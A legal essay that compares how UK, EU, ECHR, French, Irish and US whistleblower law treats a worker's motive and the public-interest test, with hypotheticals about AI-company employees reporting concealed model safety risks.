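Underhill held in *Chesterton* that the worker must genuinely and reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, but that this "does not have to be his or her predominant motive in making it". He inferred this from tribunals' power to reduce compensation for bad faith, because there would never be an award to reduce if acting mainly for another reason defeated the claim.

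Lawyers sometimes make a milder version of the same mistake. In its note on *Dobbie*, the law firm DAC Beachcroft implies that the public interest must be part of the worker's motivation, though not the only or main part. Underhill was "inclined to think" that it need not be any part, since a worker can believe that a disclosure serves the public interest without making it for that reason. He added that the point would seldom arise, because it would be odd to believe this and not be motivated by it at all.

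Some whistleblowers do know that their disclosure will benefit the public but don't care, such as an ambitious manager who reports a rival's falsified safety checks. Judge Tayler went further than Underhill's tentative remark and wrote in *Dobbie* that a disclosure made "with no wish to serve the public" can still qualify. The manager would therefore have protection, though a tribunal might reduce the award.

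Judge Tayler did identify one case in which the worker's aim could defeat the claim. He imagined an employee who tells the employer that it is discharging harmful waste, either to help cover it up or to suggest how to discharge more without being caught. The information would show environmental damage, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe that disclosing it for that purpose was in the public interest. A second employee exposes the same waste because he dislikes the managing director. He acts in bad faith, but he can still believe that the disclosure serves the public, because it will probably stop the discharge. The two cases differ in the effect that each employee expects the disclosure to have.

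### Confusing belief with motive

Samir Ibrahim worked as an Arabic interpreter for HCA International, a private hospital company. In March 2016 he told a director that patients and their families were spreading rumours that he had leaked confidential information. He asked for an investigation and wrote that he needed to clear his name. He later filed a formal grievance about the rumours and his manager's treatment of him, but the company did not uphold it.

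The employment tribunal ruled that Mr Ibrahim had not made the disclosures in the public interest, "but rather with a view to clearing the claimant's name". The Employment Appeal Tribunal read this as a finding that he did not believe the disclosures were in the public interest. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2019, because the tribunal had explained why he spoke without deciding what he believed. He might have wanted to clear his name and also thought that the hospital's patients needed to know whether someone was leaking their records.

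Lord Justice Bean said the tribunal should have asked Mr Ibrahim directly whether he believed at the time that he was acting in the public interest. If he said yes, it could have asked him to explain, and the company's barrister could have suggested that this was an afterthought. The tribunal would then have had to decide whether it believed him. Mr Ibrahim had mentioned neither the public interest nor the hospital's reputation in 2016, which counted against him but was not conclusive. Bean had some sympathy for the tribunal, because the *Chesterton* judgment had appeared only after the hearing.

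The case went back to the same employment judge. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Ibrahim v HCA International Limited*, after a hearing in October 2024, she found that Ibrahim had not believed in March 2016 that his disclosures were in the public interest. He therefore lost, more than eight years after making them. The Court of Appeal's correction still matters, because another worker with the same motive might give a convincing account of a wider concern, and a tribunal that looked only at motive would not consider that account.

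Employers can make the same mistake in their own investigations. An investigator who concludes that an employee "only raised this because of her appraisal" has explained the timing but not found out whether she also thought customers or colleagues were at risk. An employer that dismisses her on that basis does so at its own risk, as in *Beatt*.

### Counting the people affected

Alastair Dobbie was a consultant at a small London law firm and had qualified as a solicitor while working there. He told his principal, Paula Felton, in an email of 29 February 2016 that the firm would have trouble justifying hours it had billed to one of its most important clients for colleagues' work. The client was in litigation, and if it won, a judge might decide how much of its legal costs the other side had to repay. Mr Dobbie doubted that the judge would allow 250 to 300 hours for the rest of the team. He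 repeated his concerns a few days later, after losing access to his email account.

The tribunal accepted that he reasonably believed the firm had overcharged the client, in breach of its duties to the client and possibly of the rules on solicitors' accounts. It did not have to decide whether the firm had actually overcharged. But it held that he had believed the email concerned "a private matter only", because it would help one client recover its costs. It saw nothing in his wording to suggest he was trying to protect the public, or a section of the public, from solicitors who overstated their hours.

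On appeal, Judge Tayler found that the tribunal had added a requirement the law does not contain. A public interest is more likely when more people are affected, but the worker does not have to believe that the disclosure will protect a group. He gave the example of a nurse who reports a single error in giving a drug to one patient, with no likelihood that it will happen again. Even if the hospital corrects the error immediately and nobody else ever hears of it, the nurse's disclosure is in the public interest because the public has an interest in the proper care of patients.

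The same reasoning applied to the overcharged client. Only one client might have gained from Mr Dobbie's email, but the public has an interest in solicitors obeying their rules and charging honestly. The tribunal had looked only at the number of people affected. If it had used the other factors from *Chesterton*, it would have had to consider that the alleged wrongdoer was a solicitor, bound by high standards of honesty, and that the alleged wrongdoing included breaches of regulations meant to protect the public.

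Judge Tayler also warned against confusing the public interest with what interests the public. People like to read about music and sport, which often raise no issue of public interest, and they may prefer not to hear about some subjects that do. An employee who reveals a celebrity client's holiday plans does not meet the test just because millions of people would like to know them.

Mr Dobbie's firm also pointed out that he had suggested showing more of his own hours on future bills, which would have earned him more. The tribunal had not relied on this argument. On Underhill's approach, the prospect of earning more would not have defeated the claim by itself, but it might have cast doubt on whether he was thinking about overcharging at all.

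After a further hearing in September 2022, an Employment Tribunal judge held in *Mr A Dobbie v P Felton t.a Feltons Solicitors* that both disclosures were protected. But after a hearing in June 2023, a full tribunal dismissed Dobbie's claim in *Mr A Dobbie vs Ms Paula Felton trading as Feltons Solicitors* because it found that the firm had not mistreated him for making the disclosures. The Employment Appeal Tribunal gave another judgment in the dispute in May 2025, in *Mr Alastair Dobbie v Paula Felton ta Feltons Solicitors*.

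### Complaints that serve only the worker

Tribunals can also go wrong by assuming that a serious subject proves a belief in the public interest. In *Dobbie*, Judge Tayler cited *Parsons v Airplus International Ltd*, a 2017 Employment Appeal Tribunal decision, for the principle that a worker may disclose something of potential public interest without believing that the disclosure serves that interest. For example, a compliance officer might tell her employer that it lacks a licence it needs to handle customers' money. This obviously matters to the customers, but her disclosure does not qualify if the tribunal finds that she thought only about whether she might be personally liable.

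This is not a motive test. The officer satisfies it even if she mainly wanted to protect herself, provided she also realised that customers were at risk. She fails only if she had no thought of the customers at all. In practice, the same evidence, such as a string of emails about her own position, can support a finding that she was mainly protecting herself or a finding that she never considered customers, so the tribunal needs to ask her directly about them.

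The subject of a disclosure is still good evidence of what the worker believed. In *Okwu v Rise Community Action* (2019), a worker complained that her employer had not given her a mobile phone of her own or secure storage, although she handled sensitive personal information. The tribunal thought she was mainly defending her own performance. Judge Eady, in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, found it hard to see how the worker would not have reasonably believed that a disclosure about protecting such information was in the public interest, even if she also had her own performance in mind.

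*Okwu* and *Parsons* are compatible if the seriousness of the subject affects how much evidence a tribunal should want before it finds that the worker was not thinking of anyone else. Most people who report that a hospital is losing patients' records will realise that this matters to the patients. A tribunal should have a good reason, such as the worker's own admission, before it finds otherwise. A worker who complains about the size of a bonus needs to do more to show that they were thinking of others.

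Like Mr Nurmohamed, the banker in *Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe* (2020) was worried about his commission, and the tribunal repeatedly found that his real complaint was losing commission he thought was his. It did not accept that his disclosures contained information that he reasonably believed tended to show malpractice, and the Court of Appeal rejected his appeal. Lord Justice Bean thought that if the tribunal had accepted this, the banker would "no doubt" have satisfied the public-interest test quite easily. His self-interest was therefore less of an obstacle than the weakness of his disclosures.

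### Whether the test is too vague

In July 2025 the government published a study of the whole whistleblowing framework, which it had commissioned from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and which drew partly on interviews with stakeholders. According to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*, the study found that people often regard terms such as "reasonable belief" and "public interest" as subjective, vague, inconsistent and narrow, which causes uncertainty and confusion. Grant Thornton's *Appendices A to K* include a suggestion to address the "apparent need to raise perfect concerns".

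Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025) is better evidence of what people find confusing than of how many are confused, because people who agree to discuss whistleblowing law are more likely than most to have had a bad experience of it. The report also includes a disclaimer that the government department cannot guarantee the authenticity of what interviewees reported.

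Others reply that the lack of a definition makes the test flexible. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that they also argue the test does not appear to discourage workers from speaking up. According to the National Law Review, the government's consultation paper says parties rarely dispute the test because the case law is clear. That clarity helps employers and lawyers somewhat, but workers deciding whether to report something usually haven't read the case law, and tribunal records don't include those who stay silent out of uncertainty.

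The vagueness partly helps workers, because a tribunal must accept more views as reasonable when the concept is broader. A precise definition could easily exclude deserving cases. If Parliament required a disclosure to affect at least 20 people, that rule would settle many arguments about pay disclosures, but a nurse who reported one patient's wrong dose would lose her protection.

A definition would not have helped Mr Ibrahim much either. He lost in the end because of what the tribunal found he was thinking in March 2016, and none of the four *Chesterton* factors helps a worker prove that. A worker's best protection is to write in the original report who else could suffer, even in one sentence, because this creates evidence of what they were thinking at the time. In Mr Dobbie's case the first tribunal gave more weight to his email than to his detailed explanation at the hearing, because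 he had researched the law in the meantime.

### The consultation and the risks of AI

The government's consultation on the whistleblowing framework opened on 12 October 2026 and closes on 8 January 2027. It includes a proposal to pay rewards for information about economic crime. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) expects the government's response in 2027.

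The government considers the public-interest test an important safeguard and does not propose to remove it. It asks whether the test works well in practice and whether better official guidance would help. Stephenson Harwood reports that the guidance might explain the factors and the courts' interpretation in more detail and give examples of disclosures that met the test. Examples would probably help workers most, especially if one involved a worker with an obvious grudge. Guidance that set out only the factors could lead to the same mistake as in *Dobbie*, because readers tend to remember the number of people affected.

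The public-interest test will probably seldom be the main obstacle for AI employees. A report that a leading company is hiding evidence that its model can help people attack hospitals scores highly on every *Chesterton* factor. The employee may have more trouble fitting the report into one of the listed categories of wrongdoing. The government is also asking whether those categories are adequate, and it mentions risks from increasingly capable AI models to public safety, national security, and the security and resilience of critical infrastructure.

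Public safety fits the list best, because the list covers danger to the health or safety of any individual. National security and critical infrastructure have no categories of their own. Suppose a security engineer finds that her company guards a powerful model so poorly that a foreign intelligence service could copy it. She reasonably believes that reporting this is in the public interest, but her report must also fit a category on the list. She could argue that someone is likely to commit a crime by stealing the model, if she has grounds to think a theft more likely than not. She could also look for a contract or a data protection rule that obliges the company to improve its security. If neither argument works, her disclosure is not protected, however serious the weakness.

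The category for concealment does not fill this gap, because it covers hiding information only if the information itself tends to show something else on the list. Even if a manager hides an alarming test result, the employee who reports him must still reasonably believe that the result shows, for example, a danger to someone's health or safety.

Parliament has recently shown that it will add a category to make the law clearer. Before April 2026, a worker who reported sexual harassment had to argue that it fell under another category, such as a breach of a legal obligation. The government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* presents the new category as a way to clarify the law and perhaps encourage more people to report. AI employees are in a similar position, except that some of the risks they worry about may not fit any existing category.

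A worker who reports to a regulator must reasonably believe that the information is "substantially true", a condition that does not apply to reports to employers. In the consultation, the government also asks whether this condition deters people, but it worries that removing it would extend protection to less well-founded allegations. An AI employee can meet the condition more easily by separating facts from predictions. She may be sure that a test took place and that the model produced working attack code, but much less sure what would happen after release.

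Separately, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November while the consultation was open, lists whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety and security.

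## Applying the EU rule that motive is irrelevant

If the AI engineer with the grudge against her manager had worked in Berlin instead of London, she would not have had to show that she thought about the public interest. Germany must follow the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, which has no public-interest test and does not make protection depend on motive.

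Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law, and a worker usually sues under the national statute. Article 25 allows a state to treat whistleblowers better than the Directive requires but not worse, so a national law that adds a condition for protection may breach EU law.

### The conditions in Article 6

Under Article 6, whistleblowers qualify for protection if, when they reported, they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope. They must also have used a permitted channel.

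A court assesses a person's grounds for believing the information true by what they knew at the time, and they don't need complete proof. The Directive covers reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that have not happened yet but "are very likely to occur". The engineer could therefore report that her manager had told staff to leave a failed safety test out of a file, even if she had never seen the test results. But the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, exclude unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public.

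The condition about scope is harder to apply. Article 2 names ten areas of EU law, including product safety, environmental protection, public health and the security of network and information systems. A breach in these areas must concern one of the EU laws listed in a long annex. A formally lawful act can still count as a breach if it defeats the purpose of one of those laws. Article 2 also covers the EU's financial interests and the rules of its internal market, such as competition law.

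The nurse who reported wrong doses might fail this condition. Public health is one of the ten areas, but the laws listed under it deal with matters such as the quality of medicines and organs, patients' rights to treatment abroad, and tobacco. A manager who gives a patient too much of a medicine of good quality has probably broken only national law. The nurse could still qualify if she had reasonable grounds to believe the Directive covered her report, for example because her hospital's whistleblowing leaflet listed "public health" without further explanation.

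*Public Interest as a Parameter for Whistleblowing* (Özen, 2025) says that courts applying the German whistleblower statute consider the individual case and the worker's job-specific knowledge when deciding whether such a belief was reasonable. A hospital lawyer would therefore have less excuse than the nurse. Özen also thinks that if the information falls within the listed areas, a court need not examine what the worker believed about scope. Article 6 contains no such exception, but her reading is sensible because few workers have ever seen the annex.

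The last condition concerns the channel. Workers may report inside the organisation or go straight to the competent authority. States must encourage them to report internally first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and workers see no risk of retaliation. According to a Council of the European Union (2019) note on the final compromise, internal reports help to resolve problems early and avoid unjustified damage to reputations. But a worker who goes straight to the authority anyway keeps their protection.

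### Recital 32 and the engineer's grudge

Recital 32 of the Directive states that a person's motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a right by itself. The rule on motive binds member states because Article 6 contains no condition about motive and Article 25 does not let them offer less protection than the Directive requires. A national law that copied the *Street* test, under which a predominant ulterior motive defeated the claim, would therefore conflict with the Directive.

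Suppose the engineer in Berlin reports the concealed test to her company's internal reporting office, mainly because the manager blocked her promotion. The court asks what she knew about the test and whether she had reasonable grounds to think that hiding it breached a listed law. Her messages about the manager matter only if they suggest that she invented the story. If they show that she hated him but had also read his instruction to delete the results, she meets the reasonable-grounds condition.

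Her employer might then argue that it dismissed her for her hostility, not her report. Under Article 21(5), the court presumes retaliation once she establishes that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The employer must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Evidence that she had shouted at colleagues for a year might be enough, but evidence that she reported the manager out of spite should not be, because the employer would be punishing her for the motive that the Directive treats as irrelevant.

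### How the Directive deals with abuse

Three employees of a car-parts manufacturer all detest the same manager, and each accuses him of faking brake tests. The first saw figures that appeared to have been altered, although there turns out to be an innocent explanation. She is protected because her grounds were reasonable. The second repeats a guess without opening the test file on his computer, which would have shown that he was wrong. He is probably not protected, but he did not lie. The third makes up the story. Article 23(2) requires states to provide penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and measures for compensating the damage they cause.

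All three employees have the same motive, but the results differ because of what they knew and what they could easily have checked. States may not drop the penalties to be more generous to whistleblowers, because Article 25 expressly preserves Article 23(2).

The list of covered laws excludes most complaints about a worker's own job. Failing to pay a bonus, for example, usually breaches a contract but none of the laws in the annex. Recital 22 also allows states to send interpersonal grievances to other procedures, but only if they exclusively affect the person reporting. A report of bribery does not become such a grievance just because a feud prompted it.

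A worker who goes public must meet stricter conditions. Article 15 protects someone who first reported to the authority, with or without an earlier internal report, and saw no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. It also protects someone who has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency. Finally, it protects someone who has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

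None of these conditions concerns motive. An employee who goes to a newspaper out of revenge is protected if the authority ignored her report for three months. Acting purely from conscience may not protect a colleague who goes to the newspaper first when the authority would have dealt with the matter. Unlike UK law, Article 15 also has no rule against disclosing for personal gain. The recitals exclude paid reports only if they come from people whom the authorities have identified or registered as informants.

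A worker can also lose protection by disclosing too much. Under Article 21(2), whistleblowers are not liable for breaking confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the engineer sends the authority the deleted test results together with five years of her manager's private emails, she is protected for the results but probably not for emails about personal matters, such as his divorce. This requirement limits the harm a spiteful worker can do, without anyone having to prove her motive.

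### Why there is no public-interest condition

The EU's legislators listed areas of law in which too few people were reporting breaches and treated any report of a breach in those areas as being in the public interest. Özen gives two reasons why they did not also make the worker show a public interest in the particular case: the term is vague, and workers who are not lawyers might stay silent for fear of misjudging it.

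The legislators still wanted to keep private disputes out of the Directive. The European Commission's impact assessment distinguished whistleblowers from "aggrieved workers", whose reports concern personal grievances or their own working conditions. The legislators also decided not to base the Directive on the EU's powers over employment, partly because they expected that using those powers would bring in many reports about private matters, which would be expensive to follow up.

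Özen argues that the courts still need a way to distinguish public from private interests. She worries about employees using whistleblower law to protect themselves from dismissal, which German scholars have called playing the "whistleblower card". She finds it insufficient that the worker must report a breach of a listed law before the employer takes action against them, because a worker can be protected for a reasonable but mistaken belief. She concedes that an employee is unlikely to learn of a coming dismissal and then go looking for misconduct to report.

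The presumption of retaliation makes the worry that workers will report to protect their jobs more serious, since an employer who dismisses a worker soon after a report must justify the dismissal. But a public-interest test would not stop a worker who expects dismissal from gaining protection by finding and reporting real wrongdoing. The employer's best defence against such a worker is a record of poor work or attendance from before the report.

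Özen has a better argument, which concerns the work of sorting reports. She cites research led by A. J. Brown, an Australian specialist on whistleblowing, as finding that more than half of reported cases concern personal grievances. Under the Directive, an employer with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of doing so. An employer that mistakes a real report for a private quarrel may breach these duties, so employers want a clear criterion. The figure does not show that people are abusing the law, because somebody who complains about a rota through the wrong channel may be sincere.

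Özen proposes that a report is in the public interest if it concerns an area where the authorities struggle to enforce the law without insiders. This is typical where an offence has no identifiable victim to complain, where the damage is hard to calculate, or where outsiders can't easily obtain evidence. Corporate tax offences and radioactive pollution are good examples. She prefers this criterion to counting the people affected, because corruption of an electoral system harms everybody but may have no identifiable victim. She also rejects counting every offence as a matter of public interest, since an employee could then use an employer's illegal parking against them in a private dispute.

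The criterion is awkward for sexual abuse, as Özen recognises, because the victims are identifiable and could in principle complain, which suggests that enforcement is adequate. She still includes such cases because victims often fear that nobody will believe them, and evidence is hard to find. That is reasonable, but it requires a court to know how enforcement works in practice, and a worker knows less about that than about who might get hurt.

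Özen would have courts examine the worker's belief only when the information falls outside the listed areas, and would give the worker the benefit of the doubt. She does not propose to make motive relevant again. Used as she proposes, her criterion would mostly extend protection to subjects the legislators had overlooked. A court that used it to refuse protection to someone who met Article 6 would be adding a condition that the Directive doesn't contain.

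### Good faith at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is separate from the EU and still considers motive. It decides whether a state has violated the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, including by letting an employer punish a whistleblower. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), it set out six criteria:

- whether the person had a more discreet way to report
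- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- the person's motive and good faith
- the severity of the penalty.

Mr Guja headed the press department at the Moldovan prosecutor general's office. He lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians had pressured prosecutors in a case against police officers. The court wrote that a disclosure made from a personal grievance, from antagonism or for gain would not justify "a particularly strong level of protection". Good faith here therefore includes having no ulterior motive as well as honest belief. But the court found no such motive in his case, and he won.

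The criterion has seldom decided a case by itself. Özen observes that the court has never refused protection in a typical whistleblowing case merely because of questionable motives. In *Heinisch v Germany* (2011), a geriatric nurse filed a criminal complaint about short staffing at the home where she worked. She had a personal interest in the complaint because the shortages overloaded her and her colleagues, but the court accepted that she had acted in good faith, and she won.

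*Langner v Germany* (2015) came closest to being decided on motive. Mr Langner worked in a municipal housing office and, at a staff meeting, accused a deputy mayor of deliberately breaking the law by allowing a building to be demolished. The German courts found the accusation unfounded. The Strasbourg court accepted their view that he was driven by personal misgivings about the deputy mayor, who was planning to close his unit, and it did not treat him as a whistleblower who needed special protection. He lost, but might well have lost without a finding on motive, because the accusation was serious and had no proper basis.

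In *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor told prosecutors that he suspected a senior colleague of killing patients. He had looked at the electronic records but not at the fuller paper files, which would have shown him that his suspicion was unfounded. The court did not think he had improper motives, but it upheld his dismissal because he had not checked carefully enough. He would have had a similar problem meeting the Directive's requirement of reasonable grounds.

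The court reconsidered its criteria in *Halet v Luxembourg*. Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. Another employee, Antoine Deltour, had already leaked many more. Luxembourg's courts accepted that Mr Halet had acted in good faith but fined him €1,000. In 2021 a chamber of the Strasbourg court upheld the fine, largely because his documents added little new information. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, a larger panel of 17 judges, reversed that decision by 12 votes to 5 and kept good faith as one of the six criteria.

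The main disagreement was over the value of the documents. The Grand Chamber thought they helped the public understand a complicated debate about corporate tax. Özen objects that they merely satisfied public curiosity, and that information that could help a prosecution should go discreetly to an authority. But the tax arrangements were controversial largely because they appeared to be legal, so a prosecutor might have had little to prosecute. The Grand Chamber's approach can protect someone who reveals lawful but harmful conduct, while the Directive requires a breach of a listed law or conduct that defeats that law's purpose.

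The European Court of Human Rights may therefore protect a worker whom the Directive does not cover, but only if it accepts their motives, and usually after a long wait. Mr Halet won more than ten years after he handed over the documents.

### France and Ireland

France's main whistleblower law, the 2016 statute known as Sapin II, originally protected people who reported "in a disinterested manner and in good faith". The words "in a disinterested manner" caused trouble for anyone in dispute with their employer, because someone claiming unpaid wages, for example, has an obvious interest in embarrassing the company. When France adapted the law to the Directive in 2022, it replaced those words with a requirement that the person receive no direct financial reward. The amended law has applied since 1 September 2022.

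The present condition is much narrower, excluding only people who are paid directly for their disclosure. A French engineer who reports a manager out of anger about a promotion meets it, but she wouldn't if she sold the same information to a newspaper. Article 6 of the Directive has no equivalent condition, so an engineer who sold her story but otherwise met the conditions in Article 15 could argue that French law gives her less than the EU minimum.

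France also kept the words "good faith", but its highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has interpreted bad faith in this context as knowing that the facts reported are false. The test is therefore one of honest belief rather than motive. In a decision of 8 July 2020, the court added that an employer cannot prove bad faith merely by showing that the allegations were not established. Mrs Street failed the "good faith" test in the UK's former law, but she would not have failed the French one, because she believed her allegations.

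Section 5(7) of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 makes a worker's motivation irrelevant to whether a disclosure is protected. But a tribunal may reduce compensation by up to 25% if having the wrongdoing investigated was not the worker's sole or main motivation. A worker dismissed for making a protected disclosure can receive up to five years' pay. An engineer who earns €120,000 a year could win up to €600,000, but the tribunal could cut that by up to €150,000 if it found that she acted mainly out of spite.

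This reduction may conflict with the Directive. Article 21(8) requires "full compensation" for the damage whistleblowers suffer. Ireland could reply that the same provision leaves the details to national law, and that recital 32 concerns who receives protection, not how much compensation they receive. The engineer would have the better argument, because the duty to compensate appears in the chapter on protection measures, and three-quarters of her loss is not full compensation.

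Ireland has also changed how it treats personal grievances. According to Özen, a 2015 code of practice distinguished protected disclosures from complaints about a worker's own duties or conditions but gave no criteria for telling them apart. In *Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats Group* (2021), the Supreme Court of Ireland held that a worker's complaint about his own health and safety could be a protected disclosure. An amending act, in force since January 2023, excludes interpersonal conflicts that affect only the worker and complaints to or about the employer that concern only the worker.

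The exclusion applies only if the complaint is "exclusively" about the worker. A meat worker who says that his position on the production line hurts his shoulder may be complaining only about himself. If he adds that everyone in that position gets the same injury, he is describing a danger to others. The exclusion should then not apply, even if he mainly wants a different position, because section 5(7) makes his motivation irrelevant.

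### The review of the Directive

Article 27 required the Commission to evaluate the Directive by 17 December 2025 and to consider extending it, particularly to workers' health and safety and to working conditions. The review was still under way in April 2026, when national whistleblowing authorities made a joint submission through their network, NEIWA (2026). They wrote that important gaps remained in the Directive's scope, enforcement and practical operation, and that these gaps could discourage some people from reporting.

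Extending the list to working conditions would make the boundary with personal grievances more important. The list now excludes most complaints about hours, pay and workload, regardless of whom they affect. If it included working conditions, a complaint about one person's unpaid overtime could concern a listed breach, and employers would have a stronger case for an exclusion like Ireland's. Some states already have a wider list. Germany, as Özen notes, has extended its statute to breaches of employee-protection law.

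### Reports about AI

Under Article 87 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Directive "shall apply" to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them (Springlex, *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). An AI employee who reports such an infringement therefore benefits from the Directive's rule on motive.

Article 87 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission said that before then the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act, and that their main safeguard was confidentiality. Some were already protected because the conduct they reported also breached a listed law, such as one on product safety or privacy. It is less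 clear whether the Directive protects someone who reported a breach of the AI Act alone in July 2026 and lost their job in September. Article 6 of the Directive refers to what the person had reasonable grounds to believe when they reported, which is a difficulty if the Directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act.

Employees can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people professionally connected to the providers of these models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. If the employer later identifies them and retaliates, Article 6(3) of the Directive preserves their protection.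 Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

Anyone else can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires complainants to identify themselves. An employee who uses that form by mistake loses anonymity.

Whether a warning about AI qualifies depends on what the Act requires of the company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) says that providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the AI. If the engineer's company hid a test showing that such a model could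 help attack hospitals, she would have good grounds to believe it had breached its duty to address such risks.

She might also have a case if the company had followed the letter of the Act, because the Directive treats defeating the purpose of a rule as a breach. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. If the company deliberately arranged its records so that a larger training effort looked like two smaller ones, she could argue that it had defeated the purpose of that rule.

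A researcher who thinks her company is complying with the Act but building something too dangerous has a much weaker claim, however strong her evidence of danger, because she can't point to a breach. Military systems are another gap, since the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for defence or national security. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research and never places on the EU market.

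Under the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main requirements for many high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, apply only from 2 December 2027. An employee who reports in 2026 that nobody has tested such software for errors can't say the company has already breached them. She could argue that a breach is very likely to occur, but only if she has reason to think the company still won't have tested the software by then. She may do better to rely on data protection law, which already applies.

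A researcher in California can report to the AI Office, but she would need a national court in the EU to order a remedy against her employer, and her contract probably has little connection with any member state. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, tells American insiders that they may qualify for protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and advises them to consult a lawyer first.

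EU member states may protect reports that the Directive does not cover. French law protects reports of threats to the general interest even if nobody has broken a rule, and Irish law protects reports of likely dangers to anyone's health or safety. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could therefore have protection when reporting a dangerous model that complies with the AI Act. In a state that protects only reports about listed breaches, a dismissed researcher could still argue that her dismissal violated her freedom of expression, but a court that applied the *Guja* criteria would examine her motive.

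## Reading "good faith" and "reasonable belief" in United States law

In France, "good faith" means that the worker believed the report. Under the UK's old law, it also meant that spite was not the main reason for making it. American legislatures and courts have used the phrase in both senses, across dozens of federal and state statutes. Anyone reading one of these statutes therefore has to determine whether "good faith", if the phrase appears, concerns what the worker believed or why she spoke up, and whether the belief must also be reasonable.

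The verb that "in good faith" modifies is a useful clue to what the phrase requires. In the matter of Thomas Dwyer, the Department of Energy quoted a rule that protected its contractors' employees when they disclosed information that the employee "in good faith believes" shows a breach of law or a danger to the public. The phrase modifies "believes", so the rule required honesty. Minnesota's Whistleblower Act protects an employee who "in good faith, reports" a violation. Because the phrase modifies "reports" in that statute, a court can more easily read it as a condition on the employee's reason for reporting.

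Grammar doesn't settle what "good faith" means, though. Texas protects public employees who "in good faith" report a violation of law, which resembles the Minnesota wording. But in *Wichita County v. Hart* (1996), the Texas Supreme Court held that "good faith" means that the employee believed the conduct was illegal and that this belief was reasonable given the employee's training and experience.

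Suppose an analyst at an AI company hears a colleague joke that someone has deleted the safety logs. She takes him seriously and reports it without looking at the logs, which are intact. She is protected if the law requires only an honest belief, but probably not if it requires a reasonable one, because she could have checked in a minute. Under either test, it doesn't matter whether she also hoped to embarrass the person in charge of the logs.

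### Fiorillo and the federal employees' rule

The best-known American motive test came from a statute that did not contain the words "good faith". Francis Fiorillo was an officer at a federal prison on Terminal Island, California. According to the Federal Circuit's *Fiorillo v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1986), he had spent several years accusing supervisors of impropriety, privately and in the press. Some but not all of his accusations proved well founded.

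In April 1983 he sued the Bureau of Prisons, alleging that it had retaliated against him by giving him more stressful posts, and told reporters about the lawsuit. Five or six local papers ran articles. He told the reporters that two women, an inmate and an employee, had been sexually attacked five years earlier, that there had been breaches of national security, and that the prison was still "saturated with corruption". He also complained about his chances of promotion. The bureau suspended and demoted him.

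The law at the time forbade reprisals for "a disclosure of information" that the employee "reasonably believes evidences" a violation of law, mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The court nevertheless held that a whistleblower's "primary motivation" must be a desire to inform the public, "and not personal vindictiveness". An arbitrator had found that Mr Fiorillo spoke to the press for personal reasons. The court accepted that finding and ruled against him.

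The court cited *Connick v. Myers*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision about public employees' freedom of speech, for this test. Judges in such cases must weigh the employee's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in running an efficient service, because the Constitution does not list the subjects a public employee may raise. The whistleblower statute did list them, so Congress had already done much of the weighing. The court's motive test excluded people who met every condition in the statute.

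Mr Fiorillo might have lost anyway. A general charge of corruption gives a court little to assess, and the judges called his news stale. But the attacks on the two women were serious and fairly specific. Judge Davis, who agreed with the result, wrote that the private and public matters were too intermixed for the public parts to be treated separately. The UK's public-interest test would have required a tribunal to separate them, because a man bitter about promotion may still believe that the public should know about sexual attacks in a prison. Judge Newman dissented, arguing that the demotion violated Mr Fiorillo's freedom of speech.

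Congress responded in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Senate committee that worked on the bill objected to the decision and wrote that protection should not depend on whether an employee made the disclosure for certain purposes. The Act replaced "a disclosure" with "any disclosure", a change so small that a judge who read only the text could have missed that it concerned motive.

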